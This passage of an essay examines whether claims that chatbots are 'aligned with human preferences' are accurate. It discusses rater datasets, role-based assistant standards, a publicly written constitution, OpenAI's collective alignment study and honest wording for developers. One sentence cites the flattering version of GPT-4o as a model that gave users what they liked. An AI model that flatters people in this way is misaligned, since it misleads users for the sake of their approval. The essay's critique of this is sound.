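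Kirk and colleagues classify each dataset by whether it covers a broad goal or named traits, and by whether the company or its raters define that goal or those traits. The table gives one of their examples of each combination.

| | The company defines the terms | Raters define the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Broad goal | OpenAI asked for the better summary and described in detail what makes a summary good | Visitors to a website picked the better of two chatbots' answers, with no definition of "better" |
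| Named traits | Google defined safety for its LaMDA chatbot using objectives derived from its own AI principles | Anthropic asked for helpful and harmless answers and let raters interpret the words |

Companies could use "aligned" for all four, although different people decided what it meant in each case. Some researchers have asked raters directly how well an answer aligned with human values, which leaves each rater to decide what that phrase means.

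The word "aligned" isn't completely empty, since almost nobody would call a chatbot aligned if it routinely insulted its users. In Laclau's theory, vague terms also help powerful groups keep their power, but the examples don't show that companies chose the word for that reason. A company still benefits when readers assume that "human values" means their own values. It could prevent that assumption by publishing its definitions and saying who wrote them.

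### Aiming at the role of an assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think an AI system should follow standards that suit its role, as we expect a doctor or a judge to, rather than aim to match human preferences. A general chatbot's role is that of an assistant. A good assistant doesn't assume that it knows what a person wants, and it helps with a hard choice without pretending that one option is clearly best. It considers the person's deeper values as well as the immediate request, and may refuse to help harm someone else.

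A user might ask whether to leave a secure job to care for a parent. An assistant that tries to satisfy the user's preferences might infer from earlier chats that the user values money and recommend staying. A good assistant, in this sense, would explain what each choice involves and leave the decision to the user, who may not have a preference yet.

This proposal has the advantage of describing what many raters already do. If labels are judgments about how a good assistant would answer, a developer can say so, and people can debate whether its idea of a good assistant is right. The proposal also explains why a model shouldn't simply give people what they like, as the flattering version of GPT-4o did.

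The proposal would make the claim more accurate, but it doesn't settle whose standard the model reflects. Even in medicine, which has long-established professional norms, the three psychiatrists disagreed about what a good answer was. The general chatbot is a new role, largely defined by the companies that sell chatbots. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that everyone with a stake should negotiate its standards, but until that happens, a company's guideline authors will still write them.

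### Where the phrase is fair

Sometimes "aligned with human preferences" is reasonable shorthand. If a developer trains a model on votes from people who picked the answer they thought was better, the labels reflect those people's opinions, and the developer would only need to say who voted.

The phrase can also be fair when raters follow detailed criteria, if those criteria express what users want. Suppose thousands of users complain about emojis, and a guideline author tells raters to mark them down. A rater who loves emojis but follows the rule is still serving users' preferences. OpenAI says its Model Spec has evolved as the company learned about users' preferences and needs and received public feedback. This defense is only as strong as the evidence that each rule reflects what users want. A company could collect that evidence by showing users pairs of answers, one that follows the rule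 and one that doesn't, and asking which they prefer. The company also chooses which wishes to follow, and some users want things that harm them or others.

People's preference for a model's answers is weak evidence of whose standards the model follows, though earning that preference is a real achievement and a developer might argue that nothing else matters. Huang and colleagues trained one model on Anthropic's principles and another on the American public's, then asked paid raters in the United States to compare the models' answers. The models' helpfulness scores differed by 2 points on the Elo scale, which is also used to rate chess players. On the usual version of that scale, a 2-point gap means raters would pick one model about 50.3 percent of the time, and the researchers couldn't distinguish the gap from chance. People can like two models about equally even when different groups wrote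 their principles.

### Asking the public to set the standard

If the problem is that a company decides by itself what "human" and "aligned" mean, it could ask more people. The public constitution in the experiment by Huang and colleagues is the best-documented attempt. The 1,002 participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes each. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start the vote, seven of which drew on Anthropic's principles.

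*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this process as a kind of majority rule, though it considers written principles easier for the public to understand and debate than raters' choices. In fact the rule was stricter than a majority. The researchers sorted participants into two groups with different opinions and scored each statement this way:

consensus score = (share of the first group that agrees) × (share of the second group that agrees)

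A statement needed a score of about 0.72 to get in, so at least 72 percent of each group had to agree with it. If 95 percent of the larger group and 60 percent of the smaller one agreed, the statement would score 0.57 and fail, although about 83 percent of all participants supported it. This threshold protects a minority from principles it strongly dislikes. But it also keeps the subjects that most divide the public out of the public's constitution, so the company or the model has to decide those in some other way.

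The researchers removed some statements, leaving 275, and chose the cutoff. They rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because changing the principles couldn't give the model a way to do that. They didn't ask participants how to balance conflicting principles, and left this to the model. Most of these decisions seem sensible, and the researchers openly list them as subjective, but participants didn't make them. Both models also learned helpfulness from the same human feedback, so the public had no influence on that part of the training.

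OpenAI has asked the public about its policy without training a separate model. In its *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranking four answers per prompt and explaining their choices. OpenAI then had a language model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. Disagreement was greatest on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

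The 80 percent figure may overstate how well the Spec matches people's views. OpenAI notes that the ranking model had already learned from human preference data, which probably influenced how it applied the Spec. Its rankings might have matched participants' nearly as often without the Spec. OpenAI could test this by having the model rank the answers again without the Spec, or with some rules reversed, and checking how far agreement falls.

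OpenAI turned some of the disagreements into proposed changes and sent them through internal review. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by an AI vendor, one adopted change clarified that ChatGPT may write political content for a broad audience whatever the topic or politician. OpenAI didn't adopt two other ideas, political messages tailored to particular people and erotica for consenting adults, though both had considerable support. It considered tailored messages too risky because someone could use them to target voters on a large scale, and said erotica needed more research and safeguards.

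These may be good reasons. A participant who reads one persuasive message can't see the effect of a million such messages, and OpenAI hadn't asked participants to weigh such effects. But the public's view changed the policy only where OpenAI agreed with it. Participants gave OpenAI evidence but had no authority in Coyne's sense. OpenAI also didn't show them the final proposals, so it can't be sure it understood their views correctly.

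### What a developer could truthfully say

A developer can replace "aligned with human preferences" with a sentence that identifies the people involved, what they did and who made the final decision. The table has suggested wording for several kinds of training and testing, with project-specific details in brackets.

| How the developer works | Wording it could truthfully use |
|---|---|
| Selected raters apply detailed criteria | "We trained the model to give answers that paid raters judged to fit guidelines we wrote." |
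| Raters use their own judgment | "We trained the model on the choices of [number] paid raters in [countries], who decided for themselves what 'helpful' meant." |
| Users click or vote | "We trained the model partly on which answers users liked when they read them. We decided how much that counted." |
| A language model judges answers | "We trained the model on principles we wrote, as another AI model interpreted them." |
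| The public proposes principles | "[Number] adults in [country] proposed and voted on principles. We selected and reworded them, and an AI model applied them." |
| The public comments on a policy | "We asked [number] people how the model should behave, changed [these rules] and decided the rest ourselves." |
| People compare finished models | "[Group] preferred this model's answers to [other model]'s in [percentage] of comparisons." |

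The wording for raters who use their own judgment would be false if the developer had dismissed people for disagreeing with its staff. The wording for raters who apply detailed criteria would be misleading if the criteria settled only a small share of the comparisons. To use either wording honestly, a developer needs to know how it screened raters and how often they had to rely on their own judgment. It may need to get records from its labeling vendor to find out.

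Most companies combine several of these methods, so describing them may take more than one sentence. Anthropic could describe its experimental model trained on the public's principles this way: "Human feedback taught the model to be helpful. To make it harmless, we used principles that 1,002 American adults proposed and voted on, which we selected and reworded."
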